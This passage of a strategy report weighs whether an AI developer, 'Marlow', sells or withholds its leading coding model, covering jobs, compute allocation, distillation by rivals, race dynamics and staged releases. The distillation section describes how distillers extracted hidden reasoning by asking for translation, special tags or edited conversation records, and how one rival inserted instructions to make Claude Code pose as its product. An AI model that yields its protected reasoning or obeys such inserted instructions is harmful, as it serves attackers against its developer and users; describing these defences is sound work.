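The clearest evidence of harm comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the US, to compare age groups within occupations that AI affects to different degrees. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025, while employment of older developers held steady or grew.

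Many tech companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which could produce a similar pattern. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm at the same time, so that a bad year for the firm would affect both groups. Employment in the most exposed occupations still fell 13% relative to the least exposed ones, a figure that a November 2025 update raised to 16%. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

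This is good evidence that something happened to young workers in particular, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. The decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when models could barely complete a small programming task, and a comparison within firms can't rule out causes that affected junior programmers at all firms, such as a glut of computer science graduates. Vacancies also fell too early for AI to explain most of the drop. In July 2025, US tech vacancies on the job site Indeed were 36% below early 2020 levels, but most of that decline had happened by the end of 2023.

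In an October 2025 report, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, used the US government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the whole labour market. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived, and part of the shift began before the release. The share of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI stayed about the same.

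The two findings are compatible. About 1% of US workers are software developers, and few of those are under 26, so a 20% fall in that small group would hardly show up in a measure of the whole workforce. The payroll study is more relevant to Marlow, which sells to employers of programmers.

Both studies end before most of Claude Code's growth, so Marlow can't use them to judge what the agents of 2026 have done to jobs. In December 2026, Patel wrote, with a link to the Yale Budget Lab's tracker, that AI had not yet automated any white-collar jobs from end to end, as far as the data showed. Patel guessed that this was a year or two away. Most of the executives surveyed by Cunningham and colleagues also reported no effect on employment. Coding models seem to have replaced a lot of typing, many tasks, and possibly some junior jobs. Marlow shouldn't base its price on the assumption that customers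 will dismiss whole teams.

### Whether cheaper code creates more work

Suppose a piece of software now takes 24% fewer programmer hours, as in the earlier estimate. If customers buy as much software as before, employers need 24% fewer programmers. But cheaper software may sell better. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is 2, a 1% fall in price raises the amount sold by about 2%. With everything measured relative to the starting level:

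programmers needed = hours per piece of software × price^(−ε)

If AI sellers charge a quarter of the saving, the cost of programming falls by 18%. How far the price of software falls depends on how much of its cost is programming, since sales, support and servers don't get cheaper. The table assumes software companies pass all the saving on to their customers.

| ε | If programming is the whole cost | If programming is half the cost |
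|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% fewer programmers | 20% fewer |
| 1 | 7% fewer | 16% fewer |
| 2 | 13% more | 8% fewer |
| 3 | 38% more | 1% more |

Cheaper code can therefore create programming jobs, but only if demand responds strongly. If programming is half of the cost, ε has to be nearly 3 just to keep the number of jobs steady.

Douglas thinks demand for software will grow as AI makes it easier to write, because there is "dramatically more demand for software than there is good software" and earlier improvements such as compilers and web tools kept increasing that demand. Programming has grown for decades while each programmer's output rose, which supports this view. In farming, however, people didn't eat much more when food got cheaper, and most farm jobs disappeared. Amodei has used farming to describe the stages that programming might go through.

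There is little recent evidence of a boom in software. Patel told Amodei that people report starting many projects with Claude Code, but that the world didn't seem to be full of new software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI use raised the number of lines of code far more than the number of releases. A boom could still come as companies learn what to build. But writing code may never have been the main constraint on new software, in which case making it cheaper won't raise demand by much.

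If demand doesn't grow enough, the payroll study suggests that people starting their careers will suffer most of the harm. They have usually paid for their training already, and employers can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. Employers may later lack senior engineers able to check a model's work, because today's juniors would have become those engineers. The state loses income tax and pays more in benefits. The savings go to the customers who buy the model and the companies that sell it, and no market mechanism passes any of the money on to the graduates who weren't hired.

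Job losses could also hurt Marlow. Patel expects that if each new model clearly eliminates another group of jobs, AI companies will fear a public or government backlash to every release. A company attracts less backlash if it uses its models only for its own research, which gives it another reason to stop selling its best ones.

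## Dividing computing power between customers and research

Marlow's directors now have rough estimates of what the company would earn from selling the AI and what it would gain from using it in-house. A chip can't serve a customer and run an experiment in the same hour, so they next have to decide how many chip-hours to give each use.

Marlow needs enough chips to serve customers during the busiest part of the working day, so many would otherwise sit idle at night. Small experiments can use those idle chips without taking any from customers, but a large training run can't rely on them because it needs thousands of linked chips for weeks without a break. The hard choice is how to divide the chips during the hours when both customers and research need them.

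### The rule for the best split

Marlow will serve its best-paying customers first and run its most promising experiments first, so each additional chip-hour adds less than the one before in either use. The best split is therefore where the last chip-hour is worth the same in both. If the last hour of research is worth more than the last hour of sales, Marlow should move hours from customers to research until the two values are equal.

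The value of an hour of computing time sold to customers has to include the chips that Marlow will later buy with the money. A company that leaves this out will see its customers only as taking computing power away from research.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Marlow has 100 units of computing power this year and gives a share x of them to research, where x runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

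Research improves Marlow's software, so that next year each unit does 1 + 5√x times as much useful work. The square root stands for diminishing returns: a quarter of the chips produces half the gain that all of them would. Sales pay for more chips. If Marlow sold all 100 units for the whole year, it could add 150 units next year, and if it sells only some of them, it adds proportionally fewer. Marlow's strength next year is the quality of its software multiplied by the number of units it has:

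strength = (1 + 5√x) · (100 + 150 · (1 − x))

The raised dot means "multiplied by", and x is always the share that goes to research.

| Share for research | Software quality | Units next year | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 250 | 250 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 212.5 | 744 |
| 46% | 4.4 | 181 | 795 |
| 75% | 5.3 | 137.5 | 733 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 100 | 600 |

Marlow does best by giving research about 46% of its computing power. At 25%, giving research one more unit would improve the software by 1.4% and reduce next year's chips by 0.7%, so Marlow should do it. At 46%, the gain and the loss are both about 0.8%, so moving chips either way would not help.

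Marlow doesn't need to find this point exactly, because any share between 30% and 60% gives a strength within 4% of the best. Strength falls most at the extremes, especially if Marlow sells everything.

The invented numbers are plausible. A sixfold improvement in a year lies between the threefold and tenfold estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent $4 billion on computing power to serve its users. That is $1.50 of revenue for every dollar spent on that computing power, though the revenue also had to cover staff and many other costs.

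### Selling as a way of financing research

Marlow should keep selling even if research turns out to be four times as productive. Changing the 5 in the formula to 20 raises the best share for research only to about 53%, and the share never passes 56%, however large the number gets. Better software makes every chip more useful, including those Marlow would have bought with sales revenue, so Marlow also loses more by giving up those chips.

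With the original 5, if investors supply the 150 extra units whatever Marlow sells, selling adds nothing to next year's chips. Marlow should then give all its computing power to research, and its strength is 1,500.

| Case | Best share for research | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 46% | 795 |
| Research four times as productive | 53% | 2,653 |
| Investors supply half the extra units, sales the rest | 98% | 1,050 |
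| Investors supply all the extra units | 100% | 1,500 |

In this example, who pays for next year's chips matters far more than how good the AI is at research. A company that believes strongly in recursive self-improvement may still want to sell a lot, because selling helps finance the research. In an interview quoted by MBI Deep Dives, Sholto Douglas says Anthropic concentrated on coding both because it helps with AI research directly and because, to be a viable research programme, "we need economic return".

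The financing takes time to pay off. If Marlow keeps to the 46% split and the revenue from each unit sold keeps paying for 1.5 more, research gets 46 units this year, 83 next year and 151 the year after. A company that sells nothing and stays at 100 units would have more units for research in the first two years and fewer from the third. Directors who think the next two years will be decisive should give research a larger share than the example suggests, provided they have the cash.

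The proviso matters because the example treats the first 100 units as free. Without sales or investors, Marlow couldn't pay the rent on them. The example also assumes that the last customer pays as much as the first, but Marlow would probably have to cut its price to sell every hour it has. It covers only one year, so it leaves out any later gains from better models speeding up research. Strength measures only useful work, not what a rival learns from a sale or the harm that either use could do.

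The money investors put in also depends partly on sales. If they value Marlow at many times its revenue, as they did Anthropic, each dollar of sales makes it easier to raise several more. Few companies can therefore raise money regardless of their sales, and most of those that can have a famous founder or a rich parent company.

### The splits that companies report

The most detailed older estimate, from Epoch AI, is that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on computing power for serving users, which makes the research share 74%. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years.

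The bigger omission is what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this was less than OpenAI spent serving users. Even if the two amounts were equal, research would still have taken 58% of the combined total.

Epoch AI projects about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's total cloud bill that year at $16.3 billion, so the research share would have fallen to about 55%. That share could easily be off by several percentage points because it compares a projection with a reported total. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that $4.1 billion went to research and about $2.7 billion to serving users, a research share of 60%.

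Anthropic's filing for its share sale allows a better comparison because it covers two periods with the same accounting. The company's total computing expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, up 135%. The table treats the rest of the computing expense as research.

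| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Research and other computing | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Research share | 56% | 73% |

The shares are approximate. Serving users took a larger share than the table shows if Anthropic counts free use of its models as a marketing cost, and a smaller one if the cost of serving customers includes support staff. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, but that is more than Anthropic's entire computing expense, so it must include other costs, such as salaries. Shares of spending may also differ from shares of chips, because companies pay very different prices for old and new chips.

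Even so, the change is large enough to be meaningful. Revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled, and spending on research computing grew fivefold. In the first half of 2026, customers paid Anthropic about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving them, and the surplus could have covered its research computing twice. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. So customers rather than investors were paying for the research, much as they should under the financing argument.

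OpenAI has relied more on investors. It made an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026). In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, including $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, which rents out chips. The total is more than twice the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on computing power this year, according to Epoch AI.

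But OpenAI doesn't expect investors to pay for all of its computing. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation to investors put the company's future computing bill at $856 billion and its cash burn, the amount by which spending will exceed income, at $278 billion. If both figures cover the same years, customers will have to pay for about two thirds of the computing.

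These research shares are all above the example's 46%. Investors' money probably explains some of the difference, since having it in the bank lets a company sign larger chip contracts even if it doesn't spend it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts a further shift, with the leading company in 2027 using only about 20% of its computing power for customers, 35% for experiments, and just 5% to 10% to run the AI researchers themselves. Anthropic was already fairly close to that customer share in early 2026, at about 27%.

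### Chips arrive later than the money

In the example, money from this year's sales buys next year's chips, but real chips can take longer. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic typically contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. It compares Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft and must pay for them whether or not the seats are full.

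Anthropic's results have changed accordingly. In the second quarter of 2026, its computing costs rose 64% and its revenue rose 144%. In the third quarter, computing costs rose 77% and revenue only 47%. Sacra, a research firm, calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times computing costs. That ratio implies third-quarter computing costs of about $9.9 billion, about half of which was for the costly short-term chips.

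Chips that Marlow orders on long contracts with the money from its four-month lead will arrive after its rival has caught up. Marlow can get chips sooner at short-term prices, but then each sale buys fewer. If short-term chips cost twice as much, the 150 in the example becomes 75 and the best share for research rises from 46% to 67%. So the financing argument is weakest during Marlow's lead, when selling earns the most per customer. The money would still help Marlow in the next round.

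Dividing computing power between customers and research also gives a developer with long computing contracts some protection if customers leave. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing and owes much of it regardless of use, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If they left, Anthropic could give the idle chips to its researchers, but it would still have to pay for them without those customers' revenue.

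### Limiting customers and moving chips

The $6.80 that Anthropic earned per dollar is an average, but the rule depends on the revenue from the last chip-hour, which can be very different. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year came from businesses that pay for what they use. A subscriber pays a flat fee, so an extra hour of use brings in no direct revenue.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an estimate that a subscriber who uses a $200 monthly plan to the limit gets about $2,500 worth of the best models at list prices. Parekh also describes a research run at Anthropic in which a model wrote 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what such a subscriber could get in that time. If the run displaced customers who pay by use, it cost Anthropic about $1,250 in sales. If it displaced ten subscribers at their limit, it took the place of use for which they had paid about $100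 between them. (The research model was unreleased and may need more computing power per token, which would raise both figures.)

A company that is short of chips should therefore limit its heaviest flat-rate users first, and this is roughly what has happened. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro plan still costs $200 a month but now includes half as much use. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions limits at Anthropic that frustrated many customers. Neither case shows that research got the freed chips, since the companies may have given them to customers who pay more. Limits can also reduce later revenue, because a programmer who hits one in the middle of a job may try a rival's agent and stay with it.

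Moving chips between uses also takes some engineering. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to decide which work runs on which of its suppliers' chips. The company says this software took years of significant investment. A developer may be unable to switch chips to research if they serve customers through a cloud company's own service. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025 was used this way. If Marlow sells through a cloud company, it should leave those chips out of the 100 units it thinks it can divide.

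A developer can also rent its chips to other developers. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Forlini puts SpaceX's deals with Anthropic at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Under the division rule, the rental price is the minimum value that a chip-hour should produce. If neither Marlow's customers nor its researchers can get that much value from the last chip-hour, Marlow should rent fewer chips or, if its contracts allow, sublet some. The developer willing to pay the most for them may well be the rival that is four months behind Marlow.

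## Judging what rivals gain from a sale

Once Marlow puts its model on sale, the rival can sign up as a customer or pay somebody else to do it. It can then train its own model on the answers, use Marlow's model to work on its own code, or watch what the model can do. Marlow can make most of this harder, but every defence has a drawback for Marlow.

### Training on the model's answers

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation allows the answer to one expensive query to be used repeatedly, because it stays in the training set. The Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

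Distillation can't copy everything a leading model does, and the imitator still needs many chips. It works better for copying specific skills, and programming is a common target. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns against Claude, aimed at coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produced scores it could use as rewards for reinforcement learning.

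Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic trained imitators on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. An imitator trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning raised the failure rate from about 20% to 28%, which is a real loss for the distiller, but the second imitator is still useful for programming.

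Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in those three campaigns. Its later figures, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), cover periods of different lengths, so the table adds a daily average.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
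| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Distillers also move fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so Marlow can't count on a first month without distillation.

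### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

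China rejected the accusation. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry had already countered in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

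The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Nobody has published evidence that settles this. The counts of exchanges measure how much the companies collected, not how much they learned from it. Alibaba is unlikely to have gone to so much trouble for useless data, so distillation probably helps, but it may not be the main cause. The advisory also contains careless errors. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

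In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic has since tightened its defences, which may provide a better test. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, they should fall further behind over the next year. But Washington also tightened its chip restrictions in November, so either change could explain a wider gap.

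### Defences against distillation

The cheapest defence is a contract clause, which would cost Marlow almost nothing. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's forbid customers to train competing systems without permission. But distillation isn't illegal in itself, and a clause only deters customers Marlow can identify and sue. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary requests.

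Marlow can also look for suspicious patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from hundreds of accounts, because the volume from any one account may look normal. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about 850 a day per account, which a programmer running several agents might reach.

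Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It says it has lost meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning away distillers, who pay like any other customer. Its filters block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but even that can matter for coding agents, which send many requests per job. If errors occurred at random at a rate of 0.1%, a job with 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for certain blocked requests, so customers may be charged for harmless requests blocked by mistake.

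Leaving the reasoning out of the answer is not enough to hide it, because distillers have asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. Distillers also edited the record of a conversation to repeatedly try to extract the reasoning, so Anthropic stops recently opened accounts from making such edits with its newest models. Some honest developers had to rewrite their software as a result. Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning also have less information about why the model changed their code.

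Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. The estimate can only cover distillation that Anthropic notices. Distillers may also need much less data than they used to take. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million, while the Shanghai researchers built their training set from about 5,000 answers.

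As a harsher measure, the US agencies recommend slightly altering the answers when the seller suspects distillation. This would make the stolen data less useful without warning the thief. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse code without knowing it, and if the practice became public, customers who found bugs would wonder whether Marlow had put them there.

All these defences work better when other sellers use them too. If another company sells an equally good model with weaker protection, distillers will copy that one instead, and Marlow will have paid for its defences without keeping the skill scarce.

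### Using the model as a programmer

A rival can also use the model the way any customer does. The US advisory says MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and improve its own software, and inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code behave like a MiniMax product. Such use is much harder to spot than distillation because it looks like ordinary programming.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the rival's gain. If programming takes up 40% of the rival's research and Marlow's model makes it ten times faster, the rival works at 1.56 times its old pace. It then makes 6.25 months of progress in four months, a gain of 2.25 months. But the rival probably uses some coding model already. If that model makes programming five times faster, the rival is working at 1.47 times its pace without one, and switching to Marlow's model gains it only about 11 days over the four months.

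Refusing to serve the rival therefore gives the developer much protection only if nobody else sells a model nearly as good. The developer also gives up a large customer. If the rival had 1,000 technical staff who each used $2,400 of the model per workday, as the median OpenAI researcher did this autumn, it would pay about $200 million over four months at list prices.

Marlow could sell to everyone but have the model refuse to help with advanced AI research, as Patel suggests. But a hospital training a model to read X-rays writes much the same code as a rival training a language model, so a filter strict enough to block the rival's requests would also hinder the hospital. The rival could still get around the filter by splitting its project into small tasks that each look harmless.

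### Cutting off a competitor

A seller can end a customer's access if it knows the customer is a competitor. In mid-2025, while OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant relied on Claude, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to the model. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

OpenAI made a similar decision in 2026 about Cursor, a popular coding tool, after SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought it. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says OpenAI decided to end Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November and ruled out access to future models such as Astra. Programmers could still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts.

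OpenAI pointed to the record of Cursor's new owner, though nobody accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. Elon Musk had acknowledged under oath that his company xAI trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs in violation of OpenAI's terms. Cursor would have been a rich source of such data, since it steadily produces code, debugging and review. So Marlow should worry about American rivals as well as Chinese ones, and look at who owns a customer as well as what the customer does.

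OpenAI had a second motive, because Cursor competes with Codex. IDC thinks the withdrawal strengthens Codex, and that OpenAI's willingness to lose the revenue shows how much it values control over its strongest models. But the withdrawal also gives SpaceX a stronger reason to improve Grok. Start-ups that build on a model will have noticed that they can lose access to it depending on who buys them, and may arrange a second supplier in advance.

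Anthropic kept supplying Claude to Cursor. IDC suggests that Anthropic may have treated Cursor more gently than Windsurf because it needed SpaceX's computing power. If Marlow rents chips from a company that also builds models, Marlow may not be free to stop supplying that company.

### Learning what is possible

Even a rival that never uses the model learns from its success. Suppose the rival has split its researchers evenly between two approaches, one of them training agents on very long programming jobs. If Marlow's customers report that its agents work unattended for two days, the rival can move all its researchers to training on long jobs. The model's price and speed also give the rival a rough idea of its size.

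No filter prevents this. Marlow could publish few test results and avoid describing its methods, but customers and investors want evidence before they spend money. Keeping the model off the market hides the information only if Marlow also keeps quiet about the model. When Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, competitors learned how well those models score.

### A rule based on the size of the lead

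In July 2026, Big Technology proposed that a developer sell its model when it has a long lead, sell products when several developers are level, and consider keeping its best model in-house when its lead is narrow. This assumes that competition will drive down the price of the models themselves. The newsletter expects five to seven companies at the top, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, which it thinks care less about profit from AI. So far, prices have held up better than this suggests, since Anthropic's customers still pay several times what it costs to serve them. But Anthropic's margin shrank in the third quarter and OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, so competition may have begun to drive prices down.

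The newsletter also assumes that the profit will move to whoever has the best products or owns the chips to run them. Marlow rents its chips, so it would have to rely on products, and it has only four months to establish them. Products don't reliably stop leaks either. The US advisory lists Claude Code, a product, among the things MiniMax distilled. An accounting package would reveal much less, because its users see finished accounts rather than the model's code and reasoning.

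Withholding a model also means losing revenue, which the newsletter calls a real concern for companies about to sell shares. In the first half of 2026, 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from pay-by-use businesses. Without it, Anthropic would have kept about $3.3 billion, roughly half of what it spent on research computing. A company that withheld only its newest model would lose less, since it could still sell older ones, but those would compete with equally capable models and earn a thin margin.

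The rule also leaves out how much a model could help the developer build its next one, because it compares only the profit from selling the model with the profit from selling products. Including that research benefit could reverse the advice for a developer with a long lead and a strong self-improvement loop. OpenAI's treatment of Cursor partly fits the narrow-lead case, because OpenAI gave up sales to protect its own product. However, it stopped selling to only one competitor and stayed in the market.

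### What withholding does to the race

Customers who can't buy Marlow's model will buy somebody else's. The rival then spends their money on chips and uses their complaints to improve its model. Cheaper Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have already been winning users in the US, so Marlow can't assume that customers will wait.

Secrecy may also make the rival less careful. If the rival suspects that Marlow has a much stronger model in-house, it may skip safety tests to catch up before the gap grows. Marlow would then see the rival hurrying and hurry too, as in Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling suspicion.

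Whether Marlow would calm the rival by revealing its lead depends on what the rival already believes. Suppose the rival can spend $1 billion on extra chips to catch up by three months, and overtaking Marlow is worth $5 billion to it. The spending pays off only if Marlow's lead is under three months. If the rival thinks there is a 40% chance of that, it expects to gain $2 billion, which is more than the chips cost, so it buys them. Marlow could prevent this by proving that its lead is four months. If the rival thinks the chance is only 10%, it expects to gain $0.5 billion and holds back. In that case, Marlow would start a race if its lead were only two months and it revealed this.

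This example assumes that the rival cares only about money and has one chance to catch up. If leads grow by themselves, as in recursive self-improvement, proof of a long lead could have the opposite effect, because the rival might see this year as its last chance. It might also try to steal the weights.

*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, presents a more formal model of two companies that could stop developing a dangerous technology. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, summarises it in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*. Each company that scales up its technology raises the risk of a disaster that permanently wipes out both companies' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology rather than using it, and both companies know how large it is. But neither knows whether its rival would keep racing regardless or is rational, meaning that it would stop if it learned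 the other had stopped.

The outcome depends mainly on trust, meaning how likely each company thinks the other is to be rational. When trust is low, both race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, two rational companies almost always stop. The probability that they race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so if those odds are ten times higher, the probability is about a hundred times smaller.

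When companies have an intermediate level of trust in each other, a little more transparency can make things worse before a lot more makes them better. Transparency here means how quickly a company finds out that its rival has stopped development. Suppose each month of a company's own development adds a 2% risk of disaster. If it takes a year to find out whether the rival has stopped, waiting for proof adds about 22%, so the company may prefer to stop first and hope the other follows. If it takes a month, waiting adds only 2%, so both companies would rather wait for proof, and neither stops. If it takes a day, a company that secretly carries on gains almost nothing before its rival notices and resumes, so an agreement to stop together can hold.

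Marlow's situation differs from this model. There may be more than two companies in the race, nobody knows the size of the risk, and the directors are deciding whether to sell, not whether to stop. A sale provides some transparency because the rival can test the model being sold. But it shows only the minimum Marlow can do, since developers often keep something stronger in-house. Letting an outside evaluator inspect Marlow's unreleased models would probably reassure the rival more than a sale, and would leak less.

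### How the months of lead change the decision

Marlow's lead can end in two ways. The rival may catch up through its own work, or it may catch up with the help of what it learns from the sale. Let L be the lead in months, w the number of months Marlow waits before selling, and D the number of months the rival needs to match the model once it is on sale. While Marlow is ahead, it can sell something that nobody else offers for this long:

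months of exclusive sales = the smaller of D and (L − w)

Fable 5 gives a rough estimate of D. Anthropic launched it in June 2026, and by late July Big Technology was describing Moonshot's Kimi K3 as close to the American frontier. According to the US advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. Two months is a pessimistic value for D, because Moonshot must have done most of the work on Kimi K3 before June and the model still fell short of the frontier. The table compares two months with six, which assumes that Marlow's defences work well.

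| Lead | D = 2, sell now | D = 2, wait 3 months | D = 6, sell now | D = 6, wait 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 months | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 months | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

If Marlow has a one-month lead, it should sell as soon as the model is ready, because the rival will soon have its own version and Marlow has little left to protect. If the lead is 12 months, Marlow would not lose any exclusive sales by waiting three months, whether the sale leaks quickly or slowly. It could use the model for research first and still charge a high markup later, as long as it can pay its rent in the meantime.

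At four months, the answer depends on the leak. If D is two, Marlow can wait two months without losing any exclusive sales, but it loses one month of them if it waits a third. If its defences keep the rival from gaining anything before the four months are up, Marlow loses a month of exclusive sales for every month it waits, so better defences are a reason to sell sooner.

This changes the earlier estimate that withholding the model costs about $9.5 million for each day of progress gained. That figure assumed Marlow would lose three months of exclusive earnings, or $170 million, to gain 18 days. If D is two, Marlow loses only one month, or about $57 million. Withholding the model also denies the rival about eight days of progress, if the rival would otherwise have switched to it from one that makes programming five times faster. Marlow then gains 26 days relative to the rival, at about $2.2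 million per day. If its research already costs more than that per day, waiting is a relatively cheap way to get ahead.

All of this depends on Marlow's estimate of L, which could easily be wrong because the rival may also be holding back a stronger model. If Marlow believes it is four months ahead and waits two months, but its true lead is only two, it will have no time left as the only seller. It should plan around the low end of its estimate, get the model ready for sale immediately, and release it as soon as the rival seems closer than expected.

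## Choosing a delayed, restricted or weakened release

Marlow could delay selling its model, sell it to only a few customers, or sell it with some abilities blocked, rather than selling to everyone on the first day or never selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used measures like these.

### Early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. GPT-2 was no help with research, so OpenAI gained little from having the full model before the public did, except being able to watch how people used the smaller versions.

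OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began selling it in March 2023. It spent the intervening months on safety training and testing. During that time, outside experts tried to make the model misbehave, a few companies built products on it, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on it from February. OpenAI's own staff used it for programming and customer support. Meanwhile, the public began using ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model. GPT-4 could write short pieces of code but couldn't finish a long job by itself, so the delay probably gave OpenAI's research only a small head start.

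Anthropic removed Claude 3.5 Opus from its website in autumn 2024 and never released it. In a Bloomberg report that Willison (2024) quotes, a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision, while Amodei said Anthropic still planned to release the model but wouldn't commit to a timetable. Customers waiting for the model couldn't tell whether Anthropic had delayed or dropped it.

### Mythos and Fable

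Anthropic's Mythos-class models are the best-documented case of a long delay with a model that could do serious programming and research.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's staff |
| April | Also selected organisations working on cyber defence |
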